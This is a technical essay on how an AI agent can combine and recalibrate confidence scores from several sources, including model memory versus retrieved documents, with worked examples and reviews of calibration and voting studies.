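Choosing the source with the highest score can still pick the wrong one, even after each source is recalibrated separately. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and two sources behave as follows.

| Questions | A's score | A is right | B's score | B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 90% | 0.7 | 90% |
| Hard | 0.5 | 50% | 0.7 | 50% |

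Suppose sources A and B are both perfectly calibrated. B always states 0.7 and is right on 70% of all questions. An agent that picks the source with the highest score uses A on the easy questions, where A states 0.9, and B on the hard ones, where B states 0.7. The average score of the chosen answers is 0.8, but the agent is right only 70% of the time, no better than with either source alone.

Reading B's 0.7 in isolation is a mistake because when A's score is 0.5, the question is hard, and B has a 50% chance of being correct whatever its own score. An agent that used both scores could tell that the two answers are equally likely to be correct. It would gain nothing by choosing between them, but it would abstain at the right times. With a penalty of 0.4 for abstaining, it should answer only when its chance of being correct is at least 60%. Always choosing the answer with the highest score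 means answering every question, for an average penalty of 0.30. Abstaining on the hard questions lowers the average to 0.25.

With a small change to the example, the highest-score rule does worse than either source alone. Suppose B is right on all the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones, which leaves it calibrated at 0.7. The rule still picks A on easy questions and B on hard ones, but it is now right 65% of the time. The opposite choices would be right 75% of the time.

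In practice, a score's meaning changes with the type of question. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) compared questions that had one, two, four or six correct answers. As the number rose from one to six, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while its average confidence, computed from semantic entropy, fell from 60.8% to 45.2%. Over an even mix of the four types, average confidence and accuracy were within three points of each other. Measuring calibration only over the whole mix would have hidden that confidence was about 13 points too high on questions with one correct answer and about 16 points too low on questions with six.

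Confidence scores also depend on the number of answer options. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ensemble*, gave three small models the same questions with two to eight options. As the number of options grew, average accuracy fell from 90% to 67%, confidence in right answers fell, and confidence in wrong answers rose. The same score therefore means something different on a two-option question than on an eight-option one.

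### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest score creates a bias, even if each score is as likely to be too low as too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the best estimate tends to turn out worse than its estimate.

Suppose five sources each have a 0.70 chance of being right on a question, and each source's score equals that chance plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10. Every source's scores average 0.70, so no source is biased. But the highest of five normal draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, according to a table reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). The highest score therefore averages about 0.82, although the source that gave it still has a 0.70 chance of being right. The highest score would average 0.76 with two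 sources and 0.85 with ten.

An agent with a threshold of 0.80 should abstain on all these questions. A single source's score exceeds the threshold by chance on 16% of them. With five sources, at least one score exceeds it on 58%. Consulting more sources makes the agent answer far more often, even though none of them is any better.

The proof of the general result is short. Let w be the source with the highest score and b the source with the highest true chance. Then

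score of w − chance of w ≥ score of w − chance of b ≥ score of b − chance of b

The left inequality holds because b's chance is at least as high as w's, and the right one because w's score is at least as high as b's. If the scores are unbiased, the last difference averages zero, so the winner's score is on average at least as high as its chance.

Applying a threshold to a single source has a similar effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones with the best measured results. It calculates that when a candidate must score at least one standard deviation above its true value to pass, the scores that pass are too high by an average of 1.53 standard deviations. For the museum agent, if a source has a true chance of 0.70 and the threshold is one standard deviation higher, at 0.80, the answers that pass have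 an average score of 0.85.

Average overstatement is largest when the sources are equally good, because their scores then differ only by noise. With three sources whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average overstatement falls from 0.85 to 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54 after a reader led them to an error in their simulation.

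Calibrating the probabilities given all the scores removes the bias. An unbiased score averages out to the true chance of a right answer, whereas a probability is calibrated if it equals the share of right answers among the cases that receive it. If the agent's probabilities are calibrated for every combination of scores, they are also calibrated for whichever answer comes out on top, because the scores alone determine which one that is. In the example, the calibrated probability is 0.70 for every source, because the scores differ only by noise.

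Usually some of the differences are real. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with a prior, a starting belief about how the true values vary. With normal distributions it moves every score toward the average:

corrected score = average + h² · (score − average)

Here h² is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from true differences. Suppose the sources' true chances and the errors in their scores both have a standard deviation of 0.10, so that h² is 0.5. The highest of five scores then averages 0.86, and its true chance averages 0.78. Choosing that source raises accuracy by eight points over the average source, half the sixteen-point gain implied by the raw score. Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy because somebody has to supply the prior. An agent's developers can at least estimate it from a log of past questions with known answers.

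A correction that shrinks every score by the same proportion keeps their order and changes only the decision to abstain. If one source's scores are noisier than the rest, they shrink more, and that source may lose first place. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing among treatments after randomized experiments, likewise concludes that the best correction depends on what the decision-maker wants from it.

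### Recalibration methods and the data they need

Platt scaling passes a raw score through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) applies it to P(True). Let z be the difference between the model's logits (its raw values before conversion to probabilities) for "True" and "False", and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Then

raw score = σ(z)

recalibrated score = σ(αz + β)

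The paper fits α and β on 500 labelled question-answer pairs. If z is 3, the raw score is 0.95. With α = 0.5 and β = −1, it becomes 0.62.

Temperature scaling, which divides z by a temperature T, is the special case with α = 1/T and β = 0. It needs only one number per source, but with two options it cannot move a score across 0.5. Unlike Platt scaling, it therefore cannot correct a source that gives a score of 0.80 and is right 40% of the time. Isotonic regression is more flexible than either because it can fit any curve that never falls as the raw score rises, but with few labels it can fit chance variation.

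Developers fit these maps separately for each source. If a source is right 80% of the time, they can estimate its accuracy from 500 labelled answers with a standard error of about two percentage points. With 100 answers the standard error is four points, which is too large to distinguish two sources of similar quality. The maps also need refitting when the prompt changes, as Kim and Kang's results showed.

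Percentile matching needs no labels. It replaces each score with its rank among the same source's past scores, so a score higher than 90% of them becomes 0.9. This removes differences of scale but also hides differences in quality between sources. The *ClashEval* experiments, covered in the next section, test it with a model's memory and a retrieved document as the two sources. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) combines three models that check text for fabricated claims. It avoids using one threshold for all three because their confidence distributions differ, so a common threshold would let through very different shares of their judgments.

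A joint model of correctness comes closest to the ideal rule. It estimates each answer's chance of being right from all the scores together, and often also from the question type and which answers match. In the easy-and-hard example, it would learn from past questions that B has a 50% chance of being right whenever A's score is 0.5.

| Method | Numbers to fit | Labels | Corrects A at 0.95 and B at 0.80 | Corrects the easy-and-hard example |
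|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile matching | none | none | no | no |
| Temperature scaling | one per source | for each source | yes | no |
| Platt scaling | two per source | for each source | yes | no |
| Isotonic regression | a curve per source | for each source, and more of them | yes | no |
| Joint model | grows with the number of inputs | for all sources on the same questions | yes | yes |

The joint model's data are the hardest to collect. Three sources with five score levels each have 125 combinations, and most logs would have no examples of many of them. A regression can fill these gaps by assuming a simple relation between scores and correctness, but that assumption may be wrong. The log must also record whether the answers that the agent rejected were right. Otherwise, the data contain the same selection bias that the model should remove.

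*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) fitted a small model of this kind, a logistic regression with seven inputs, to one language model's answers. The inputs included the level of agreement among four samples and whether the winning answer matched a separately generated one. On 100 questions, of which the language model got 62 right, the regression had an AUROC of 0.83. The language model was right on 47 of the 50 questions with the highest confidence scores, 6 of the next 25, and 9 of the last 25, so the score identified a half with mostly correct answers but did not correctly rank the rest. The same 100 labels were used for fitting and testing, though each question was left out of the fit used to score it, and the paper calls for independent data.

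Zhao and colleagues built a much larger joint model for groups of cooperating agents. It uses decision trees and 245 inputs, mostly measures of entropy, to pick the candidate answer with the highest predicted chance of being right. They report better accuracy in every arrangement of agents they tried. But all the agents in a group ran on the same language model, so the result does not show that the method works across different models.

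Xu and colleagues' Self-Ensemble deals with the effect of many options without using labels. It splits the options at random into smaller groups, asks the model about each group, and averages each option's probability over many splits. This raised average accuracy by 6 to 12 points on three models, compared with 2 to 4 points for vector scaling, which uses labelled questions to fit a multiplier and an offset for each option. Self-Ensemble makes one model's scores comparable across options, but it doesn't provide a common scale for different models.

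### Voting and shared errors

The simplest alternative is to ignore the scores and take the answer that most sources give. If three sources are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote on yes-or-no questions is right 89.6% of the time. Voting requires no labels, but it does not help with the museum ticket, where three sources gave three different prices.

A vote that counts all sources equally can lose to its best member. With independent accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, the majority is right 86.8% of the time. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives the optimal weights for questions with two possible answers. A source with accuracy p gets the weight

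w = log( p / (1 − p) )

If both answers are equally likely at the outset and errors are independent, each source multiplies the odds of its answer by p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the source is right. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each source's weight is ln(p/(1 − p)). For three sources with p of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, the weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The two weaker sources together have a weight of 1.69, so the strongest source's answer is still more likely to be right when both of them contradict it.

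But when both weaker sources contradict the strongest one, its chance of being right drops from 90% to 62%. Under the highest-score rule, the system would still report 0.90 and answer, even with an answering threshold of 0.80.

Some systems vote first and use scores only when no answer has a majority. In *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026), three models judge how well a product matches a search. If at least two agree, the system takes their answer. If all three differ, it averages the probability each model gives to each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest average. The system uses this method instead of a trained combination because, according to the paper, it needs no calibration data and cannot overfit.

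Scores can also weight the votes, with mixed results. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled GPT-4.1 nano 16 times per prompt on eight classification tasks and found that weighting each sample by its verbalized confidence beat a plain majority vote. Althoubi, as noted earlier, found no significant gain, perhaps because the tasks or models differed. Both studies weighted samples from a single model, so neither tested whether one model's weights suit another.

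All these calculations require the sources' errors to be independent. If three sources are each right 80% of the time and all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, the chance that they are right is 98.5% if their errors are independent, but only 80% if they always err together.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard with 349 models, every pair agreed more often than the 12.7% expected by chance. On another, with 71 models, 97.5% of pairs did. More accurate models had more similar errors, so replacing weak sources with strong ones may give the agent less variety to choose from.

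*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six more, 36 did. An attractive wrong option can produce such agreement even between models with little else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares two models' agreement with how often other models choose the same wrong options. Separating agreement due to attractive options from agreement due to similarity between the models helps explain the errors, but an agent loses the same amount in both cases.

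A majority vote can be substantially less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Unequal accuracy may explain part of the vote's poor result, but shared errors must explain much of it. If fifteen models were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 95% of the time. The paper concludes that no way of combining the answers without labels can recover the information the models jointly hold. This conclusion goes further than the paper's evidence, which covers only an unweighted vote.

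Shared errors also hurt the highest-score rule. If the agent's memory, a web page and a larger model all give the museum's old price, every available answer is wrong, so ranking them cannot help. Even when one source has the new price, the old one may get a higher score. A joint model fitted to past questions can learn that agreement among these sources is weak evidence and abstain more often, but it cannot supply an answer that no source gave.

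### Comparing calibration across models

A developer who wants to avoid these problems by using only models known for good calibration will find published comparisons harder to use than they look. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) tested the verbalized confidence of 15 models from 2025 and early 2026. Its 200 multiple-choice questions cover spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known texts, and facts that a model could not know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The table shows five of the models. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had stated its own overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

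| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The evidence for that is thin, since its Brier score ties with that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimals and the two ECEs differ by less than the variation between runs. A clearer difference appears in the last column. The Claude model improved on a constant by 0.079 and the Gemini model by 0.040, so Claude's scores carried more information about which of its answers were right.

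Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.1, did worse. Such guessing is well calibrated but right only a quarter of the time, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 was right on two-thirds of the questions and its scores beat a constant. A low Brier score is therefore a poor reason to pick a source.

These numbers also show how examples A and B could arise with real models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence of about 25% or between 80% and 100%, and was far too confident overall. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question. An agent that chose the model with the higher confidence score would probably often choose the weaker model, though the benchmark did not test this.

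Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, explain why accuracy confuses such comparisons. Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence q and is right on a share a of them, with a no higher than q. Then

ECE = q − a

Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q)

If two models always state 0.9 confidence and are right 80% and 60% of the time, their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30 and their Brier scores are 0.17 and 0.33. The more accurate model looks much better calibrated, although both express confidence in the same way. In 40 comparisons of model pairs on real datasets, a larger advantage in accuracy tended to go with a larger advantage in ECE (the correlation was −0.67, negative because a lower ECE is better).

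They propose three ways to control for accuracy:

- Compare the models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong.
- Reweight one model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. In the example, each right answer of the better model gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of 2. Its accuracy becomes 60% and its ECE 0.30, the same as the other model's.
- Have both models score the same pool of answers, including each other's.

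In 72% of 120 comparisons, at least one of these methods reversed the ranking by raw ECE. Each comparison paired a larger model with a smaller one, or the same model with and without written reasoning. Individual methods in individual settings reversed 0% to 53% of the size comparisons and up to 65% of the reasoning comparisons. All the models were open. Yang and colleagues leave the effect on abstention and on choosing between models to future work.

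The correction matters less for an agent than for a study of how models express confidence. Recalibration would replace each model's 0.9 with its actual accuracy anyway, and the agent would rightly prefer the more accurate model. Scoring a common pool of answers is the closest of the three to the agent's task, and it can also reveal when a model favors its own answers.

### Tests with several language models

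Few experiments test the highest-score rule directly on several language models. Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*, come close. They used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Ministral and Llama 3.1. Because the models' token probabilities are not comparable, they had every model score every answer:

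score of answer j = (1/N) · Σ (average log-probability per token of answer j under model i)

The sum runs over all N models. Agrawal and colleagues call this a calibrated score, but it uses no labels and isn't fitted to accuracy. It measures how probable an answer is under all the models together. The same models score every candidate, which removes the differences of scale, but an error can still score high if every model assigns it a high probability. Three models need nine scoring passes, and each must make its token probabilities available.

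The researchers mostly used the score to break ties when no answer had a majority. On ARC, a set of school science questions, taking one answer from each model and breaking ties at random gave 83.9% accuracy. Using the joint score instead raised this to 89.0%, compared with 86.0% for three samples from Qwen2.5 alone. Applying the score to every question gave 88.5%. They argue that this brought no further gain because models are very unlikely to agree on a wrong answer, but the studies of correlated errors contradict that claim.

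Results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are less convincing. With one answer per model, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 70%, which the paper also gives as the maximum possible from choosing among those answers. But applying the score to every question gave 71%, which is above that maximum, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. With three answers from each model, the joint score gave 77.2% accuracy, while nine samples from Qwen2.5 alone gave 82.6%. The three models did better than Qwen2.5 alone only after they debated their answers over several rounds, which raised their accuracy to 84.9%.

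According to the paper, uncalibrated scores may still work in some settings. However, it gives no result for an agent that picks the answer given the highest confidence score by its own model, so the experiments do not show how much accuracy this rule gains or loses.

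## Choosing between the model's memory and a retrieved document

Researchers have studied one pair of sources, a model's memory and a document retrieved by a search tool, more closely than most. The model answers the question once without the document and once with it in the prompt. If the answers differ, the agent can compare their confidence scores and use the answer with the higher one. But adding a document changes the scale of the scores, so they aren't directly comparable even though the same model produces both answers.

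### The ClashEval experiments

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this comparison in *ClashEval* on 1,294 questions about drug dosages, news, sports records, dates, names and places. (The paper's counts for the six domains add up to only 1,278.) Each question came with a document that contained the right answer. The researchers also made copies of each document with the answer changed by graded amounts. They multiplied numbers by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century. For names and places, they made a slight, a significant and a comical change, so Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

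Models followed the document less often when its answer had been changed by a larger amount. In one question about a drug's maximum daily dose, the right answer was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 from memory. It adopted the document's figure when that was 30 or 45, but kept 20 when the document said 3, 12 or 300. Models also followed the document less often when their own answer had a higher token probability. This effect was modest. A rise of 10 percentage points in that probability lowered the rate of following by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the domain.

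The table covers the cases where exactly one source was right. The accuracy column gives equal weight to cases where only memory was right and cases where only the document was right.

| Model | Followed the document when only memory was right | Kept memory when only the document was right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% | 74.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% | 65.8% |
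| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% | 50.0% |

An agent that always used the same source would be right in half of these cases, so Llama 3 gained nothing from having both sources. All six models are from 2024 or earlier.

Wu and colleagues then tried two corrections on the three models that gave access to token probabilities. Both use the answer with the higher score. The first scores each answer by its mean token probability. The second converts that mean to a percentile among answers of the same type (with or without a document). The results for GPT-4o follow.

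| Rule | Accuracy | Wrongly followed the document | Wrongly kept memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the answer given with the document in the prompt | 61.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Use the answer with the higher probability | 69.3% | 19.4% | 4.3% |
| Use the answer with the higher percentile | 75.4% | 10.7% | 8.5% |

The last two columns are shares of all cases, which is why 30.4% is half of the 60.8% in the earlier table. Comparing percentiles also raised accuracy from 53.9% to 70.1% for GPT-3.5 and from 50.0% to 64.9% for Llama 3. Using memory more often does not by itself explain the gain. When the researchers randomly replaced GPT-4o's answers with its answers from memory until it wrongly kept memory at the same rate, 8.5% of cases, accuracy was only 57.5%.

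### Why raw probabilities misled

A model that has a document in its prompt can copy the answer from it, and copied words tend to get a high probability whether or not they are true. Wu and colleagues found that the probabilities of answers from memory were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. They describe the probabilities of answers given with a document as extremely "right-tailed", evidently meaning bunched near 1. Comparing the raw probabilities therefore favors the answer from the document.

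In the museum example, suppose the model answers "18 euros" from memory with a probability of 0.92, then reads the web page and answers "22 euros" with a probability of 0.97. If the scores for answers from memory are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 0.92 is higher than 92% of them. But 0.97 might be higher than only 40% of the scores for answers given with a document. Choosing the higher raw score gives 22 euros, while choosing the higher percentile gives 18 euros, which is wrong if the museum has raised its price.

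Percentiles also don't correct for differences between subjects. GPT-4o's answers from memory had an average probability of 0.47 on news questions and 0.50 on sports records, but it got 9% of the news questions right and 63% of the sports questions. A single percentile scale would treat a news answer and a sports answer with the same probability as equally trustworthy. Separate scales for each subject would also hide this difference in accuracy.

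### When most documents are right

Percentile matching also ignores how reliable each source is overall. If the two sets of ranks were unrelated, the method would choose memory in half the comparisons, however rarely memory was right. This suits *ClashEval*, whose accuracy figures weight the two sources equally, but a good search tool may be right in nearly every conflict.

The next table uses the GPT-4o results to estimate roughly how accurate each rule would be for different shares of conflicts in which the document is right. It assumes that changing the share does not change a rule's accuracy on cases where only memory is right or on cases where only the document is right. The paper does not break down the corrected results this way, so the estimates also assume that answers matching neither source are equally common in both kinds of case.

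| Share of cases in which the document is right | Always use the answer given with the document | Higher probability | Higher percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 47% | 62% | 74% |
| 50% | 62% | 69% | 75% |
| 80% | 79% | 78% | 77% |
| 95% | 87% | 83% | 77% |

The percentile rule scores 14 points higher than the uncorrected answers when the document is right half the time, and 10 points lower when it is right 95% of the time. The two do equally well when the document is right about 76% of the time. GPT-4o's memory was right on 46.7% of questions in this dataset. At that rate, and if its errors are unrelated to the document's, the 76% figure corresponds to a search tool that returns a correct document about 74% of the time.

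Wu and colleagues warn that their dataset contains more wrong documents than real retrieval would produce, but they don't recalculate the accuracies for a more typical mix. A developer who adopted the percentile rule because of the 75.4% accuracy could make a good search tool less useful.

### Letting the model weigh the two answers

An alternative to a fixed rule is to show the model both answers and have it decide. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, compared the two approaches. They call the goal situated faithfulness, which means giving the right answer whether or not the document is right. Their measure is

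situated faithfulness = (accuracy with right documents + accuracy with wrong documents) / 2

A wrong document cannot help the model with a question it could not answer from memory, so accuracy with wrong documents can be no higher than accuracy without any document. If the model is right 60% of the time from memory, the highest possible score is 80%.

They tested each question with both a right and a wrong document. Most of the wrong documents were synthetic, but for one dataset they collected Reddit posts that contained real factual mistakes. The rules they tested included both comparisons from *ClashEval* and simple thresholds, such as using the memory answer if its confidence is above 0.5 and the document's answer otherwise. For the approach without a rule, they warned the model that the document might be wrong. In one version, the model wrote its reasons for believing its own answer,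 checked the document against them, and then chose.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did better with their own judgment than with any rule, improving on the usual way of using documents by up to 24.2 and 17.8 points, respectively. Rules worked better for the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The researchers then had Llama write pairs of explanations, one for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, which a prompt had told it was right. Training it to prefer the explanations for right answers raised its average score by 8.9 points.

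Like the *ClashEval* accuracies, the situated faithfulness score gives right and wrong documents equal weight. An experiment in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the practice of adding retrieved text to a prompt.) The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write down the document's answer and its own, compare them, identify the claim that caused any conflict, and then choose an answer. They tested this on 2,250 questions, each with an original and an altered document.

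| Method | Accuracy with altered documents | Accuracy with original documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 63.0% | 84.9% |
| Writing out and resolving the conflict | 78.1% | 67.2% |

The longer procedure gained 15 points on altered documents and lost 18 on original ones. It is the better choice only if fewer than about 46% of the documents are right. If 90% were right, its overall accuracy would be 68%, compared with 83% for the ordinary prompt.

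The written reasoning may also have little influence on the model's choice. Chen and colleagues inserted into it a false statement that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the document completely. Accuracy with altered documents fell from 78.1% to 28.0% for Gemini but barely changed for three Claude models. The inserted statement was partly an instruction to follow the document, so the drop for Gemini may overstate the influence of its reasoning.

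### Following the document whatever the prior certainty

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gives reason to doubt that an agent can skip the separate memory answer and rely on the model to resist false documents about facts it is sure of. The study put one confidently worded false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about creative works. It used Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how well a model would know each fact.

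When the false sentence was the only context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. A fact's fame made almost no difference to these three models, and the rate was at least 97% even for the most viewed third of the facts. DeepSeek V3 was similar, at 94%, but Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence on 72% of the most viewed facts and 95% of the least viewed.

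The models followed the false sentence less often when they had already given their own answer in an earlier turn of the conversation. GPT-5.5 then followed it on 95% of the least viewed facts and 71% of the most viewed. Claude's figures were nearly the same, but Gemini still followed it about 95% of the time or more at every level of fame. Stating the earlier answer within a single prompt had much less effect or none on the three closed models.

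The instruction had the largest effect. In another test of 100 questions, all five models followed the false sentence every time when the prompt told them to use only the document. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 12%, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%. A developer can make some models rely almost entirely on either source by changing the prompt, but a developer who writes the prompt before seeing the question cannot know which source will be better for it.

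Page views are a crude measure of certainty, and Jeripity Venkata, working alone, used artificial one-sentence documents. Real pages contain more material that a model could check. Still, the results support *ClashEval*'s procedure, which gets the memory answer and its score in a separate call, before the model sees the document. Chen and colleagues instead asked for the model's own answer with the document in view, so the document may have influenced that answer.

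### Blending the sources token by token

Some methods combine the two sources while the model is writing. At each position the model has one distribution over the next token without the document, p, and another with it, p_doc. Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine them as

q(token) ∝ p(token)^(1−λ) · p_doc(token)^λ

The weight λ runs from 0, which uses only the model's memory, to 1, which uses only the distribution with the document in the prompt. Suppose the next token is the museum price. From memory, the model gives "18" a probability of 0.85 and "22" a probability of 0.05. With the web page in the prompt, those probabilities are 0.10 and 0.85. Counting only these two tokens, "18" has a 59% share at λ = 0.5, and "22" has a 66% share at λ = 0.7.

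*CoCoA* sets λ separately for each token from three quantities:

- the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions are;
- the entropy gap, which is how much the document lowers the model's token entropy;
- the margin between the two most likely tokens when the document is in the prompt.

*CoCoA* gives the document more weight when it changes the model's output distribution a lot and makes the model more certain. On NQ-SWAP, a question set in which researchers replaced the answer in each passage with a different one, Llama 3 70B scored 88.3% with *CoCoA*, 70.1% with AdaCAD, an earlier method of the same type, and 55.7% with ordinary decoding. On 500 questions that included both conflicting and non-conflicting documents, *CoCoA* scored 9.1 points higher than AdaCAD overall.

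However, NQ-SWAP counts the substituted answer as correct, so a method scores well by copying the document. Khandelwal and colleagues also used the reference document for each of their other question sets. Their results show that *CoCoA* follows documents closely, but they don't show whether it can recognize a wrong one.

The published formula for λ also contradicts its explanation. Khandelwal and colleagues write that greater conflict pushes λ toward 1, but in the formula a higher conflict score lowers λ. λ cannot exceed 0.5 unless the document increases the model's uncertainty by more than the divergence between the distributions. The experiments may have used a different formula, which anyone implementing the method would need to check.

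*Parameters vs. Context* (2025) describes CK-PLUG, a method that changes a token's probabilities only when the document raises the model's entropy at that token, which the method treats as a sign of conflict between the document and the model's memory. The user chooses a setting between 0 and 1, where lower values favor the document and higher values favor memory. In tests of Llama 3 8B with altered documents, raising the setting from 0 to 1 increased the share of answers that matched memory from 10% to 72%, counting only answers that matched either source. Developers can use the setting to rely more on documents from a good search tool and less on those from a bad one, but it is not a probability that either source is right.

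An automatic version sets the number from the two entropies. It improved accuracy by 0.8 to 2.3 points on ordinary questions from one standard set, with documents retrieved from Wikipedia. Both *CoCoA* and CK-PLUG need the model's full token distributions, so they can't be used with most closed models.

### Setting a prior on trust in the document

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no rule can work well everywhere unless it takes account of how often documents are right. Let π be the share of right documents where the agent operates. If the right and wrong documents themselves stay similar and only their proportions change, any fixed rule has an average score of

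score = π · (score with right documents) + (1 − π) · (score with wrong documents)

This is a straight line in π, and the estimates for GPT-4o above follow the same logic. The line rises for a rule that copies the document and may be flat or falling for a rule that uses memory. An agent that knows π can use the best rule for that value, so it always does at least as well as any fixed rule.

It also needs evidence about which source is right. For a conflict in which at most one source is right, Bayes' rule gives

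odds that the document is right rather than memory = prior odds × evidence ratio

The prior odds are how often the document is right in such conflicts, divided by how often memory is right. In the log of museum-type conflicts described earlier, the web page was right 70% of the time and memory 15%, so the prior odds are 70 to 15 before the agent looks at any score. The evidence ratio is how likely the observed evidence is if the document is right, divided by how likely it is if memory is right.

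A measure of how much the two sources disagree may not help determine which one is right. AdaCAD gives the document more influence as the gap between the two next-token distributions grows. It measures that gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays the same if the distributions are swapped. Pham Van and Tran tested whether the divergence still helped to identify the right source. With Llama 3.1 8B and wrong documents, the average divergence was 0.375 on questions the model could answer from memory and 0.367 on those it could not. In 267 cases where memory was right and the document wrong, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 70% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary prompt that allowed the model to use both sources or abstain. They did not test CoCoA, whose formula is not symmetric.

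Their own system keeps the two sources separate for longer:

1. The model writes short factual notes from memory about the question and the retrieved facts, in six separate runs. The system counts how many runs produce each note.
2. A small trained network estimates the chance that each note is true and converts it into a phrase such as "I believe" or "I am not sure".
3. The model reads the document and the notes, then reports the document's answer, its own answer and whether they conflict.
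4. A trained selector estimates each answer's chance of being right, adjusts the answers that come from the document for the prior π, and chooses the likeliest answer if its chance is above 50%. Otherwise it abstains.

The 50% threshold is Chow's rule for a score of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The adjustment for the prior is

logit(new chance) = logit(old chance) + logit(π) − logit(π₀)

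Here logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), and π₀ is the share of right documents in the selector's training data, 25%. Suppose the selector estimates a 40% chance that the web page's price, 22 euros, is right. If 90% of pages are right where the agent operates, the odds become 27 times as high and the chance rises to 95%. If only 5% are right, the chance falls to about 10%.

As the paper describes it, the adjustment leaves the memory answer's probability unchanged, which is a flaw when the two answers conflict. If the selector had given 18 euros a 50% chance, that chance should rise to about 75% when only 5% of pages are right. The adjustment leaves it at 50%, which does not clear the threshold, so the agent abstains unnecessarily.

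Pham Van and Tran tested the system on questions where they could change the context alone, using facts from Wikidata as the documents. They scored each method by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. On the larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that relied mainly on the document scored 64 to 72 when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. Given the true value of π, the new system scored 21 to 26 points above the best alternative on that model when 10% to 50% of the contexts were right. With Llama 3.1 8B the gain was 4 to 12 points. The gain disappeared for both models as the share of right contexts approached 100%, where following the document is already the best policy.

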